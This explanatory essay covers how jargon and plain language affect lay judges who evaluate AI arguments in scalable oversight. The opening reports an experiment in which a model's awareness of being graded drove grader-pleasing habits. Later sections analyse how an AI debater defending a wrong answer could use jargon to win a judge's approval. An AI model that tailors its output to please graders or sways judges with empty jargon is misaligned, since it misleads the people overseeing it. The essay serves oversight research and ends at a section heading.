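The researchers then tried to suppress this awareness. They recorded the model's internal activity as it read "The Assistant is writing code", and again as it read a version adding that the assistant was in training and would be graded. The difference between the two recordings gave them a rough pattern of activity associated with being graded. While the model worked on the exercises, they shifted its activity away from that pattern, slightly enough that the quality of its output barely changed.

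Three habits became less common in the text it wrote for users:

- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

The model's reward for behaviour also fell, which suggests the graders had been rewarding these habits. The content of its solutions mostly stayed the same.

This is direct evidence that a model's awareness of a grader can change its style, but weak evidence about density. The researchers measured three habits, all of which add words, and jargon was not one of them. The experiment also used a version of the model that differed in important ways from the one Anthropic released. When the researchers rewrote the exercises to look more like real work, the habits declined even though awareness of grading fell only modestly, so something else was contributing.

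The same researchers found that the model showed little awareness of grading when Anthropic's staff used it for ordinary coding. Users complain about dense prose in ordinary work, so a model's belief that it is being graded at that moment is unlikely to be the main cause. Graders could still have made the style a habit during training. An AI grader that understands "gated on" has no reason to mark the phrase down, but a lay grader might. This explanation is a guess that the published experiments don't test.

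### Instructions to write for an absent reader

Whatever the causes of dense prose, a user can ask for clearer text. Anthropic gives developers instructions to add when Fable 5 works unattended for a long time. Under these instructions, the model may use shorthand while it works, but it should write its final message for someone who has seen none of that work. The message should open with the outcome, use complete sentences, spell out its terms and leave out any labels the model made up while working, since the reader doesn't share them.

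The guide also tells the model to keep a message short by choosing what to include, not by squeezing everything into fragments, abbreviations and jargon. If the model can't be both brief and clear, it should put clarity first.

Anthropic says these instructions reduce the problem but gives no figures. The blogger at slhck.info found that asking for plain English didn't always work. Newer models may need less help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found these models communicate more clearly than earlier versions. But Anthropic is describing its own product, and its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still includes advice on progress updates and final reports. Developers can also train models to write more clearly, as a later section discusses.

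The instructions suit someone who wants to act on a result, but a lay judge has to evaluate the argument for it. One instruction tells the model to "drop details that don't change what the reader would do next". Applied to the blood-pressure trial, this could produce "The drug lowers blood pressure by 6 points", which opens with the outcome and contains no jargon. A model that assumed the people who stopped were no different from the rest could leave out that assumption as a detail, and the judge would never see the claim she most needed to question.

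## What novices miss in text written by and for experts

A trial statistician who reads "ITT null; PP shows −6 mmHg; non-adherence ignorable, so the PP estimate is causal" understands much more than the words state. She knows why researchers compare people by assigned group, and she may remember trials in which the sickest patients were the first to stop taking the drug. A lay judge has only what is on the page. Psychologists have studied this difference for decades, mostly with chess positions, physics problems and school texts. Their results suggest that a glossary would make up for only part of it.

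### How physicists and students sort the same problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted the problems into groups by how they would solve them, without pencil or paper.

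The undergraduates sorted the physics problems mainly by the objects in them, putting problems about blocks on sloping planes in one pile and problems about spinning things in another. The doctoral students sorted by physical law, so two problems that looked nothing alike could share a pile if conservation of energy solved both. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and each group made nearly the same piles as before when it sorted the cards again. The novices sorted consistently, but their categories didn't indicate how to solve the problems.

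Novices also had no trouble finding the important words. In another part of the study, eight novices and eight experts circled the words that helped them judge how hard each of 20 problems was. The experts circled fewer words, almost all of which the novices had also circled. But the experts used these words differently. When two physicists explained how they chose a method, they mentioned features like "no external forces" or a "before and after situation", which a reader often has to infer because the problem doesn't state them. Two novices almost never mentioned such features.

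A technical term can also mislead a novice who has learned it. Chi and colleagues wrote two problems that were worded in terms of energy but depended mainly on conservation of momentum. A student who had completed one mechanics course filed both under "Conservation of Energy".

In another problem, a block falls from a given height onto a spring, and the solver must find the spring's maximum compression. One physicist was already considering conservation of energy after the opening phrase, and eventually planned to set the block's energy at the top equal to the energy stored in the spring at the bottom. A novice remembered correct formulas for the block's weight and the spring's force, and set them equal because both gave a force. His answer was wrong because the block is still moving when the spring's push balances the block's weight, so it goes on compressing the spring.

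The study was small, and some parts compared only two experts with two novices. Mason and Singh later gave a similar task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*. They found considerable overlap between the better beginners and the graduate students, so "novice" covers a wide range of ability. Still, most of these beginners had taken more physics than a typical lay judge.

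### Chunking

Chi and colleagues relate their findings to earlier research on chess by Chase and Simon. A strong player who glimpses a position from a real game can rebuild much more of it from memory than a beginner can. Strong players recognise familiar groups of pieces and remember each group as a unit, or chunk. Most of their advantage disappears if the experimenter scatters the pieces at random, so they don't simply have better memories.

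Anyone can chunk familiar material. The digits 10661945 are eight things to remember unless the reader sees them as two dates, 1066 for the Battle of Hastings and 1945 for the end of the Second World War.

Much jargon labels a chunk, a set of ideas that an expert recalls together. For the statistician, "ignorable" brings back who stops taking a drug, what would make their stopping harmless to the analysis, and what usually goes wrong. A one-line definition gives the lay judge the word's meaning but not the past cases the statistician knows. Unlike the statistician, she also has to keep the definition in mind while she reads the rest of the sentence.

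### Filling the gaps between sentences

Readers also have to connect one sentence to the next, as in "The baby had a hole between the two sides of her heart. Her skin looked blue." Someone who knows that one side of the heart holds blood that has not yet picked up oxygen, and that such blood is darker, will see that the hole let the dark blood out into the body. Other readers will not see how the two facts are connected.

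McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) tested what happens when a writer fills such gaps. They gave school students versions of a science text that differed in how fully they spelled out the connections. Students who knew little about the subject did better with the fuller text. On questions that tested understanding, students who knew more did better with the sparser one, apparently because they had to work out the connections themselves. Editing Research's *How less clarity could improve active processing* (2022) quotes the researchers' conclusion that overly explicit writing "prevents the audience from actively processing what we have to say".

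If so, no single text suits everyone, and a specialist may be right to find the plain version tedious. When the reader is a lay judge, the advice is to spell out the connections.

The effect is not reliable, however. McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, tested 511 high-school students on texts about ecosystems or the campaign for women's right to vote. The researchers added connecting words and repeated key terms in one version of each text, and removed them in the other. This was a real test of comprehension, meaning that students had to answer questions about the material and not just rate how well they had understood it. The average scores hardly moved:

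| Text | Fewer connections | More connections |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystems | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| Women's right to vote | 34.4% | 33.9% |

For the voting text, the researchers did find a small benefit from the added connections once they allowed for students' reading skill and prior knowledge, but no sign that the benefit depended on how much a student knew. Prior knowledge itself strongly predicted scores.

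McCarthy and colleagues suspect that their edits often missed the parts of the text that the questions were about. That seems plausible, and it matters for anyone rewriting an argument. A judge who reads "therefore" can see that two sentences are connected but may still not know how. In the blood-pressure argument, the specialist already wrote "so", but the judge needs the unstated claim that justifies it, which is that if stopping had nothing to do with blood pressure, the people who carried on are a fair sample of everyone.

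### The curse of knowledge

An expert who wants to help a novice has to know which gaps the novice can't fill, and experts tend to be bad at this. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) called the problem the curse of knowledge. In their experiment, one group of students forecast companies' profits from past figures. Other people, who had seen the actual profits, then predicted those forecasts. Their predictions leaned towards the actual profits, even though the forecasters could not have known them and the predictors had money at stake. Trading against one another in a market reduced the bias by about half.

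Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience in a practical skill to predict how long beginners would need for a complex task. The most experienced people made worse predictions than those with moderate experience, and techniques meant to stop them from underestimating the time helped little.

Writers seem to make the same mistake, though neither experiment was about prose. In *Is all the stuff about neurons necessary?*, a research team in Newcastle reports holding focus groups with members of the public to improve its lay summaries of a study on thinking and memory after a stroke. These readers spotted jargon that the researchers had missed because they were so used to it. Hinds' result suggests that someone with a little training might also be worth asking, since she can follow the argument and still remembers which parts were hard.

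### Would defining every term be enough?

An obvious remedy is to define every term and leave the judge to decide. This works only if all of the following are true:

1. The writer can tell which terms need defining.
2. The judge reads the definitions.
3. A judge who reads a definition understands the term.
4. A judge who understands the terms can follow the argument.
5. A judge who can follow the argument can tell whether it is right.

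The curse of knowledge makes the first premise doubtful if the writer works alone. This is probably the easiest to fix, because outsiders can mark the words they don't know, and Wu and colleagues showed that a model can learn to predict those words from a reader's earlier ratings.

The best-known evidence about whether definitions help comes from an experiment in which 650 American adults read three short paragraphs, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Some people got versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and others got plain wording. For example, Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020) reports that the plain version replaced "motion scaling and tremor reduction" with a description of software that steadies the robot and makes its movements more accurate. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in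 *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, and Shulman, Dixon and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, report different results from these same participants, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Half of the jargon group could move the mouse over an underlined term to see a definition, which used the same words as the plain version. Readers rated how easy the text felt to read on a 7-point scale. The jargon versions averaged 4.57 and the plain ones 5.27, and offering definitions made no clear difference. People who read jargon also reported less interest in science and felt less qualified to discuss it.

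Shulman told the university's news office that difficult words signal to readers that they don't belong, and that a definition can't undo this. But in a 2020 interview with Social Science Space, *Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought*, she says that readers who could look up the terms chose not to. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the second premise, at least for casual readers and optional definitions, but poor evidence about what happens when someone reads a definition.

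The study also measured only how the text felt to readers. Psychologists call this feeling processing fluency, and it can change while comprehension presumably stays the same. Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, describe an experiment in which people expected an exercise routine to take longer when the instructions were in a hard-to-read font. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure comprehension directly. One statement on their scale was "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me", and a definition can explain "laparoscopy" without making the word feel familiar.

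Some readers do want definitions. *User Experiences of the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's Evidence Summaries*, a study of a website that summarises health research for the public, reports that people liked the site's pop-up definitions and that four wanted a glossary on every page. These were opinions too, but a judge who has to reach a verdict may be more like these readers than like someone filling in an online survey.

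Shulman and Bullock's pandemic experiment offers some support for the idea that motivation matters, since jargon did not make messages about the urgent topic, COVID-19, feel harder. But the experiment included no definitions, and the researchers concede that news coverage may have made the COVID-19 terms too familiar to count as jargon. Partway through, the researchers also raised the payment from $0.80 to $2.00 to recruit people faster, and the better-paid participants found the messages about 0.7 points harder to read. Those participants took part up to a week later, so the money may not be the reason. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that paying judges more would make jargon easier for them.

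*Du jargon à la prise de décision* (Turgeon, 2024), a master's thesis, offers a better test of definitions because it puts them where readers can hardly miss them. In the study, 400 adults in Canada and the United States each read eight short passages about invented diseases. Some passages had no definitions, some had poor ones in brackets, some had good ones in brackets, and some replaced the jargon with plain words. For "virulence", the good definition was "ability to cause disease" and the poor one was "pathogenicity". Passages with good definitions felt about as easy as the plain ones, while those with poor definitions felt no easier than those with none.

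Turgeon then showed readers one technical term linked to each passage, asked whether they knew it and had them define it:

| Version of the passage | Said they knew the term | Defined it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon, no definition | 57.0% | 20.4% |
| Jargon, poor definition | 58.4% | 21.1% |
| Jargon, good definition | 65.6% | 22.8% |
| Plain words only | 56.0% | 22.9% |

In Turgeon's thesis, more people thought they knew the term when they had a good definition, but they were not clearly better at defining it. This is weak evidence against the third premise and for poor calibration, because people who read the plain version, which left out the term, defined it just as well as anyone else. Either the test was too crude to detect what people had learned or some of them got their answers elsewhere. Turgeon had already excluded more than 500 people, mostly because their answers seemed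 to come from AI, and over a quarter of the remaining answers were unusable. The thesis also tested single words, so it can't show whether definitions helped anyone understand a passage.

A definition written in ordinary words can still confuse novices. Some users of the McMaster site struggled with "range within which the average value might fall", an attempt to explain a statistical term in plain English. They presumably knew what "range" and "average" meant, but might not have known why an average that somebody had already calculated should have a range.

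The physics experiments count against the fourth premise. A glossary explains the words in a text, but the experts often relied on features the text didn't mention. A student could look up every word in the spring problem and still not think to compare the start of the fall with the end.

### Three ways to miss the same mistake

The spring problem can also show why the fifth premise fails. Suppose the block weighs 10 newtons and falls 75 centimetres before it touches the spring, which pushes back with 1 newton for every centimetre of compression. A novice would answer 10 centimetres, where the spring's push equals the block's weight, but conservation of energy gives 50 centimetres.

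Suppose an AI system defends the wrong answer by arguing, "Equilibrium holds at kx = mg, so maximum compression is mg/k, or 10 cm." One judge can't follow the argument because she doesn't know the words or the symbols. Definitions could solve her problem, and an experimenter could check whether they had worked by asking her what "equilibrium" means here.

The same argument can be put in plain words: "The spring's push equals the block's weight at 10 centimetres, so that is as far as it goes." A second judge knows all of these words but doesn't notice that the conclusion depends on an unstated claim about where falling objects stop. To discover this, the experimenter would have to ask her what else must be true for the conclusion to follow. The judge needs someone to write the missing step into the argument.

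With that step added, the argument includes the sentence "A falling object stops at the point where the forces on it balance." A third judge understands this perfectly and agrees with it, but it is false. When the forces balance, the block stops speeding up and is moving at its fastest. The spring needs another 40 centimetres to bring it to rest.

The third judge could explain the argument well in her own words, so asking her to do so would not reveal the problem. The experimenter would have to show her true and false versions of the step and see whether she could tell them apart. A familiar example might help her where further definitions wouldn't. If she drops a bag of flour onto a spring kitchen scale, the needle will swing past the flour's weight before it settles.

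## Why jargon can make a weak argument look complete

The wrong answer to the spring problem used the word "equilibrium". A judge who doesn't know the word should notice that she is missing something and withhold her verdict, but readers don't always do this. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. People found an empty explanation more satisfying if it contained jargon, even when the jargon made it harder to understand or the words were invented.

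### Circular, minimal and complete explanations

The participants read explanations of why some candy gives off sparks of light when crushed. A circular explanation only restates what happens: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A complete explanation gives each step between cause and effect: crushing hard sugar builds up static electricity, the static discharges energy, and some material absorbs that energy and releases it as visible light. A minimal explanation gives only part of the mechanism, for example that crushing causes electrical changes that end in a flash.

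The researchers put jargon into these texts in two ways. One version kept the plain words and added technical ones, so that the candy is crushed "and charged leptons collide". The other replaced plain words with jargon and stayed about the same length, as in "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released." Leptons are a family of particles that includes the electron, and visible light is an electromagnetic wave, so a physicist would learn little more from either version than from the plain one.

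Three experiments, each with about 730 people from an online survey site, tested one level of explanation apiece. Every participant read three explanations, one about the candy, one about crystals that form in wine and one about how scented candles might cause bladder cancer. They rated each on 7-point scales. The averages below follow from the researchers' statistical models:

| Explanation | Version | Satisfying | Comprehensible |
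|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Plain | 2.81 | 4.25 |
| Circular | Jargon added | 3.49 | 4.15 |
| Circular | Jargon replacing plain words | 3.21 | 3.77 |
| Minimal | Plain | 3.91 | 4.82 |
| Minimal | Jargon added | 3.89 | 4.22 |
| Minimal | Jargon replacing plain words | 3.60 | 3.88 |
| Complete | Plain | 4.40 | 5.23 |
| Complete | Jargon added | 4.32 | 4.68 |
| Complete | Jargon replacing plain words | 4.01 | 4.40 |

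Adding jargon to a circular explanation raised satisfaction by 0.68 points, and replacing plain words with jargon raised it by 0.40. For the minimal and complete explanations, adding jargon made no clear difference, and replacing plain words with it lowered satisfaction. Jargon lowered comprehensibility ratings in every case except when it was added to circular explanations, where the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. These ratings are readers' opinions of how well they understood, since nobody tested their understanding.

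Even with jargon, the circular explanations averaged less than 4, the middle of the scale. Readers didn't think they were good, only less bad.

### The gap-filling account

Cruz and Lombrozo think that laypeople can tell when a plain circular explanation leaves something out, but that when it includes an unfamiliar term, they assume the term supplies what was missing. One version of the candle explanation mentions "base excision repair", a way cells mend damaged DNA. A reader who has never heard of it may suppose that it is the link between candles and cancer, and feel that the matter has been explained.

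The term "non-adherence ignorable" could have the same effect if a judge assumes it adequately accounts for the people who stopped taking the drug.

To test the idea, the researchers asked 1,014 people how much each explanation had gaps, or missing information. Jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and made readers see fewer gaps in them. For complete explanations, jargon had no clear effect on satisfaction and a smaller effect on the gaps readers saw.

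The researchers then used mediation analysis to divide jargon's effect into a part associated with readers' gap ratings and a part that wasn't. For circular explanations, 0.48 points of the effect were associated with lower gap ratings and 0.37 were not. This fits the account, but mediation analysis can't show which judgment came first. Readers gave both ratings on the same page, and someone who already likes an explanation may report fewer gaps in it.

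The researchers also ruled out the possibility that the jargon taught readers something, as "charged leptons" might help a person who half remembers some physics. They scrambled the letters of the technical terms, so that in an explanation of why food waste in landfills produces greenhouse gases, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". The 509 readers in this experiment still found the circular explanations more satisfying and less full of gaps when they included the scrambled words.

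Another 1,012 people read circular explanations presented as social media posts. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* quotes the one about candy, which attributes the light to the crushing of "candy plotens", which don't exist. The posts with invented words again did better, and this time the whole effect was associated with the lower gap ratings.

The invented words raised satisfaction by roughly 0.4 points in the first of these experiments and 0.3 in the second, at most about half the effect of the real terms. Real jargon may have conveyed a little meaning to some readers or just sounded more convincing. The comparison is loose because the experiments also differed in other ways. Still, part of the effect evidently doesn't depend on understanding the words.

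Readers might also like jargon because it suggests that the writer is an expert. Jargon made the writer seem more expert for both complete and circular explanations, but it raised satisfaction only with the circular ones. Perceived expertise therefore can't fully explain the increase in satisfaction. It could explain part of it, because jargon raised perceived expertise more when the explanation was circular.

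Lombrozo tells Horizons that jargon is often a good cue to expertise, and she doesn't think laypeople should distrust a text for containing it. That is sensible advice about human writers, who usually learn a field's vocabulary along with some knowledge of the field. It is less helpful for judging AI systems, because a language model can use the vocabulary of almost any field fluently whether or not its argument is sound, and in a debate both sides can do so.

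Cruz and Lombrozo also point out that satisfied readers aren't necessarily irrational, because they may take an unknown term as a sign that somebody understands the matter, even if they themselves don't. In the first three experiments, jargon made people more eager to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. This caution helps a patient who can ask her doctor, but scalable oversight is meant for cases where the judge may have no expert to ask.

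The minimal explanations don't fit the gap-filling account well. One of them says that burning candles cause "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes" that end in cancer. That leaves out nearly everything, so jargon should have had plenty of gaps to fill, but adding it didn't make the explanations more satisfying. Perhaps the vague phrase had already made the gap less obvious, but this is only a guess, because the researchers didn't ask about gaps in that experiment.

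The result matters for AI arguments because a capable model defending a wrong answer will rarely write anything as empty as the circular candy explanation. The wrong answer to the spring problem, for example, has a formula and reasoning behind it. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that jargon might also hide other defects, such as weak evidence, but they didn't test this.

### Two ways to reduce the effect

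If readers overlook a gap because a term seems to fill it, making them look at the gap should reduce the effect. In one experiment, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and then rated it again. For the candles, the question was "How do dangerous chemicals induce changes in cell replication?" Only the complete explanation contained the answer; the circular one left it out.

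Jargon gave circular explanations an advantage of about 0.95 points before the question and about 0.55 afterwards. This drop is better evidence for the gap-filling account than the mediation analysis alone, because the researchers changed how readers thought about the gap instead of only measuring it.

The benefit to a judge is smaller than those figures suggest. Only about half of the change came from lower ratings for the circular explanations with jargon. The rest came from higher ratings for the plain circular ones, even though those explanations hadn't improved. The question also made people slightly less satisfied with complete explanations, by 0.13 points on average. In this experiment, unlike the earlier ones, jargon also gave complete explanations a small advantage of 0.13 points.

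The other corrective was to have readers write their own explanations. After 512 people rated four circular explanations, two with jargon and two without, they explained each phenomenon in their own words and rated the originals again. Satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose by 0.13. Jargon's advantage shrank from about 1.1 points to about 0.5.

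So each exercise removed roughly half of the effect. Writing seems to work better, since most of the change came from lower ratings for jargon. But everyone in the writing experiment read only circular explanations. People who struggle to put a sound technical argument into their own words might rate it lower too, and the exercise would then make them harsher without making them better at telling good arguments from bad.

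### How well readers think they could explain it

People in the writing experiment also predicted how highly another person would rate their explanations. After reading jargon, they expected ratings about 0.8 points higher than after reading plain text. After they tried to write the explanations, the difference shrank to about 0.2 points.

Few participants could use the terms they had read. After the researchers excluded people who had copied text from the internet, used AI or refused to answer, 374 participants remained. Only 22.3% of the explanations they wrote after reading jargon contained any jargon.

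In the last experiment, 421 new participants rated the explanations that the 374 earlier participants had written. Explanations that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those by people who had read plain text. Explanations that left it out did not score clearly higher. The new participants had never seen the original texts, so the jargon impressed them through other people's explanations.

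Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that jargon would make people overestimate their explanations. It didn't, because people in every group underestimated them. The researchers then looked at whether the writers who expected the highest ratings were the ones who got them. They measured this by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Writer | Before writing | After writing |
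|---|---|---|
| Read plain text | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Read jargon and kept it | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Read jargon and lost it | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Before writing, people who later had to do without jargon had almost no idea how well raters would receive their explanations. Their estimates improved after they tried to write one, but even the strongest correlation between estimates and ratings is weak. The researchers chose this analysis after their original prediction failed, so it should be replicated. It also doesn't measure a judge's calibration, because the raters were laypeople who liked jargon, and an explanation could please them without being correct.

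### Irrelevant science and borrowed authority

Psychologists had noticed related effects well before these experiments. Someone who says that experts misjudge novices because of circuits in the frontal lobe has explained where in the brain something happens, but not why. A reader could still find that explanation more scientific. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues named this the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations in 2008, and Eriksson described a "nonsense math effect" in 2012. According to Cruz and Lombrozo, several such studies found that the added science helped poor or circular explanations most. They also report that the extra length doesn't fully account for the effect.

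Writers of misinformation can use jargon to make a weak argument look complete. In *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation*, an interview study with older adults, one participant believed a false claim that sunscreen causes breast cancer because the speaker "named the chemicals that were in the sunscreen". Another participant was more cautious and said she would look up unfamiliar words.

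Larger experiments have tested other signs of science, though not jargon by itself. O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) ran four, with nearly 2,000 Americans in total, using false claims that a made-up virus was a bioweapon and that genetically modified food causes cancer. People who trusted science were more likely to believe and share the claims that came with scientific references. Trust in science is usually good, but here it made people easier to fool, presumably because they took the references as evidence without being able to check them.

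These effects can be small. *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?* found that pseudoscience made misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and genetically modified food more credible, but describes the effects as generally limited.

### When jargon puts readers off

Jargon can also make people harder to persuade, as Bullock and colleagues found in the experiment on self-driving cars, surgical robots and bioprinting. This doesn't conflict with the candy results, because Bullock's jargon replaced plain words in paragraphs that made sense without it. When Cruz and Lombrozo replaced plain words with jargon in complete explanations, people found them less satisfying too.

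Jargon and complicated wording can have opposite effects. Hansford and Coe (2019), in *Linguistic Complexity, Information Processing, and Public Acceptance of Supreme Court Decisions*, varied the language that described two court decisions. Complex language made people less willing to accept the less divisive decision, while legal terms made them more willing to accept a ruling. This may be because legal terms suggested authority, while complicated wording only made the text tiring to read.

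The reader's aim can matter as well. Huang and Wang (2024), in *Overcoming Confirmation Bias in Misinformation Correction*, gave people a correction of false information about climate change, with or without jargon. They asked some readers to concentrate on accuracy, asked others to concentrate on making a good impression and gave the rest no particular aim:

| Reader's aim | Effect of jargon on the correction |
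|---|---|
| Accuracy | Positive |
| Making a good impression | No difference |
| None given | Negative |

Readers who aimed for accuracy were less angry when the correction contained jargon, thought about it more carefully and found it more credible. A lay judge has been told to get the answer right, so she most resembles these readers. Jargon helped a true correction here, but Huang and Wang didn't test whether it would help a false message as much. If jargon makes any message more credible to people who are trying to be accurate, a conscientious judge is more susceptible to its influence than a casual reader.

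### A judge with two arguments to compare

Together, the averages in the candy, wine and candle experiments predict that jargon will help the worse side of an argument more than the better one. Jargon helps circular explanations, but it doesn't help complete ones and may hurt them.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a judge reads a complete explanation and a circular one for the same fact, and picks whichever satisfies her more. Individual ratings vary a good deal around the averages. After Cruz and Lombrozo allow for some people being more generous than others, the remaining variance is 2.61 for circular explanations and 2.20 for complete ones. If the judge's ratings vary as much as that and follow a bell curve, the chance that she picks the circular explanation is

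$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{-d}{\sqrt{2.61 + 2.20}}\right)$$

where d is the difference between the two averages and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Complete explanation | Circular explanation | Difference (d) | Chance of picking the circular one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 1.59 | 23% |
| Plain | Jargon added | 0.91 | 34% |
| Jargon added | Jargon added | 0.83 | 35% |
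| Jargon replacing plain words | Jargon added | 0.52 | 41% |

In the last row, an honest specialist writes as she would for colleagues, while her opponent adds jargon to an empty argument. The judge still prefers the better explanation, but only slightly more than half the time.

These percentages could be too high. The participants saw explanations one at a time and on different subjects, and a judge who saw two explanations of the same subject side by side might notice that only one has steps. If the bad argument were minimal rather than circular, jargon would not make it more appealing, although its rating would be higher to begin with.

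More importantly, readers rated how satisfying the explanations were, not whether their conclusions were true. A judge may find an explanation satisfying and still think it false, or accept the conclusion of an unsatisfying one for other reasons. The questions also presented every phenomenon as a fact, so readers never had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Cruz and Lombrozo leave open how far their results apply to real decisions.

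In *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025), 1,853 mock jurors read an expert witness's testimony about DNA left on an object by touch. Jurors who found the explanation more satisfying rated the witness as more expert, and in turn were more likely to reach a verdict that agreed with the testimony. The witness's education, gender and direct contact with the evidence did not consistently influence the verdict. This makes it plausible that whatever raises satisfaction also sways decisions. But the researchers varied how confident, clear and fluent the witness was rather than how much jargon the witness used.

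Olivia Bullock, who led the experiment on robots and bioprinting, varied the jargon in a mock trial about financial fraud. More than 1,000 people read expert testimony that used either terms like "defalcations" or plain words like "misused funds". The University of Florida's *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (2026) reports that those who read the jargon voted guilty more often and felt less sure of themselves. Bullock's explanation, given in Temple Law's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?*, is that jurors found the text hard to read and blamed their discomfort on the defendant.

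This differs from gap-filling because these jurors were uncomfortable, not satisfied. The result shows that a change of vocabulary can change a verdict when the facts stay the same, but we can't tell whether the verdicts got worse, because the defendant was fictional and there was no correct verdict to compare them with.

To find out, an experimenter would need to present arguments for right and wrong answers, each in a plain and a technical version, and count correct verdicts. A later section describes an AI debate experiment with a jargon condition. Debate might also reduce jargon's effect, because an opponent can ask a follow-up question that the reader wouldn't think of, such as how colliding leptons produce light. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiment, a question of this kind removed a little under half of jargon's advantage, even though readers had to notice for themselves that the explanation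 didn't answer it.

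## Why plain language can make a lay judge overconfident

Putting an argument into plain words removes jargon that could hide a gap in it. It can also make a lay judge overestimate her ability to evaluate the argument, which psychologists call the easiness effect.

### The easiness effect

*The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which laypeople read short arguments for invented medical claims. Some versions were full of technical terms, and others replaced these with familiar words. Readers found the plain versions more persuasive, and after reading them felt surer of their own verdicts and less inclined to ask an expert.

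The researchers think this extra confidence is a mistake, because someone who can follow a few paragraphs about a disease still lacks the background to tell whether they are true. But a reader who has understood an argument has more to judge it by than one who hasn't, so she may be entitled to a little more confidence. These experiments can't show how much more, because the claims were invented and no verdict on them could be right or wrong.

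Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017), in *When science becomes too easy*, found the same pattern with real journalism. Fradera (2017) describes the study in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*. Each of 73 German adults read two articles from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*, and two digests written for specialists. Before each one, they imagined a friend asking about its topic, for example whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were less likely to say they needed an expert, though they still weren't completely confident. The specialist digests also kept technical details that the popular articles left out, so readers may have been responding to those as well as to the vocabulary.

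Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes the researchers' suggestion that simplified accounts give readers the impression of a fairly complete picture. Plain text may create this impression by giving no sign that anything is missing, though a technical term can also create it by seeming to fill the gap.

*A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025) describes two common explanations for the effect. Readers may assume that a subject is simple because the text about it is simple. Or they may take the ease of reading as a sign that the text is true and that they know the subject well. Research on repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, gives the second explanation some support. In all three data sets that *The illusory certainty* (2024) analyses, people were more confident in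 their judgments about statements they had seen before, whether or not the statements were true.

### When readers already have an opinion

Most of these experiments used claims that readers knew nothing about. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, used claims that readers had already made up their minds about. They recruited 66 German students and analysed the answers of 43, all of whom strongly believed that people are the main cause of climate change.

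Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two blamed human activity, either methane emissions or the clearing of forests, and two blamed natural causes, either solar cycles or changes in the earth's orbit. One text of each kind used technical terms and abbreviations, and the other translated them. The claim itself was always in plain words, so students could tell whether they agreed with it even if they couldn't follow the argument. They answered on 7-point scales:

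| Average rating | Human cause, plain | Human cause, technical | Natural cause, plain | Natural cause, technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the claim before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreed with the claim after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Felt able to decide from what they knew | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wanted to rely on an expert's verdict | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |
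| Found the author credible | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |

When the claim matched the students' beliefs, plain wording made them about a point more confident in their own judgment and about a point less interested in an expert. Plain wording made no clear difference when the claim contradicted their beliefs. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that readers become more aware of the limits of their knowledge when they disagree with a claim, much as they do when a text is difficult. If so, a judge is most at risk of overconfidence when an AI system's plainly worded claim matches what she already believes.

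The agreement ratings support this less well than they first appear to. After reading, agreement was 0.84 points higher with the plain text than with the technical text for human causes, and only 0.21 points higher for natural ones, but the ratings already differed before reading. Relative to the students' initial ratings, the plain text's advantage was similar for both, at 0.56 points for human causes and 0.46 for natural ones. For human causes, the plain text hardly changed agreement, while the technical text lowered it by half a point, so the gap seems to come more from difficult wording putting students off than from easy wording persuading them.

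The students also explained their verdicts in writing to an imaginary friend. After reading a technical version, more than a third mentioned how hard the text was, but only 7% to 14% mentioned how clear it was after reading a plain one. A judge may therefore notice that confusion is affecting her verdict but overlook the effect of clarity.

### Larger experiments with different results

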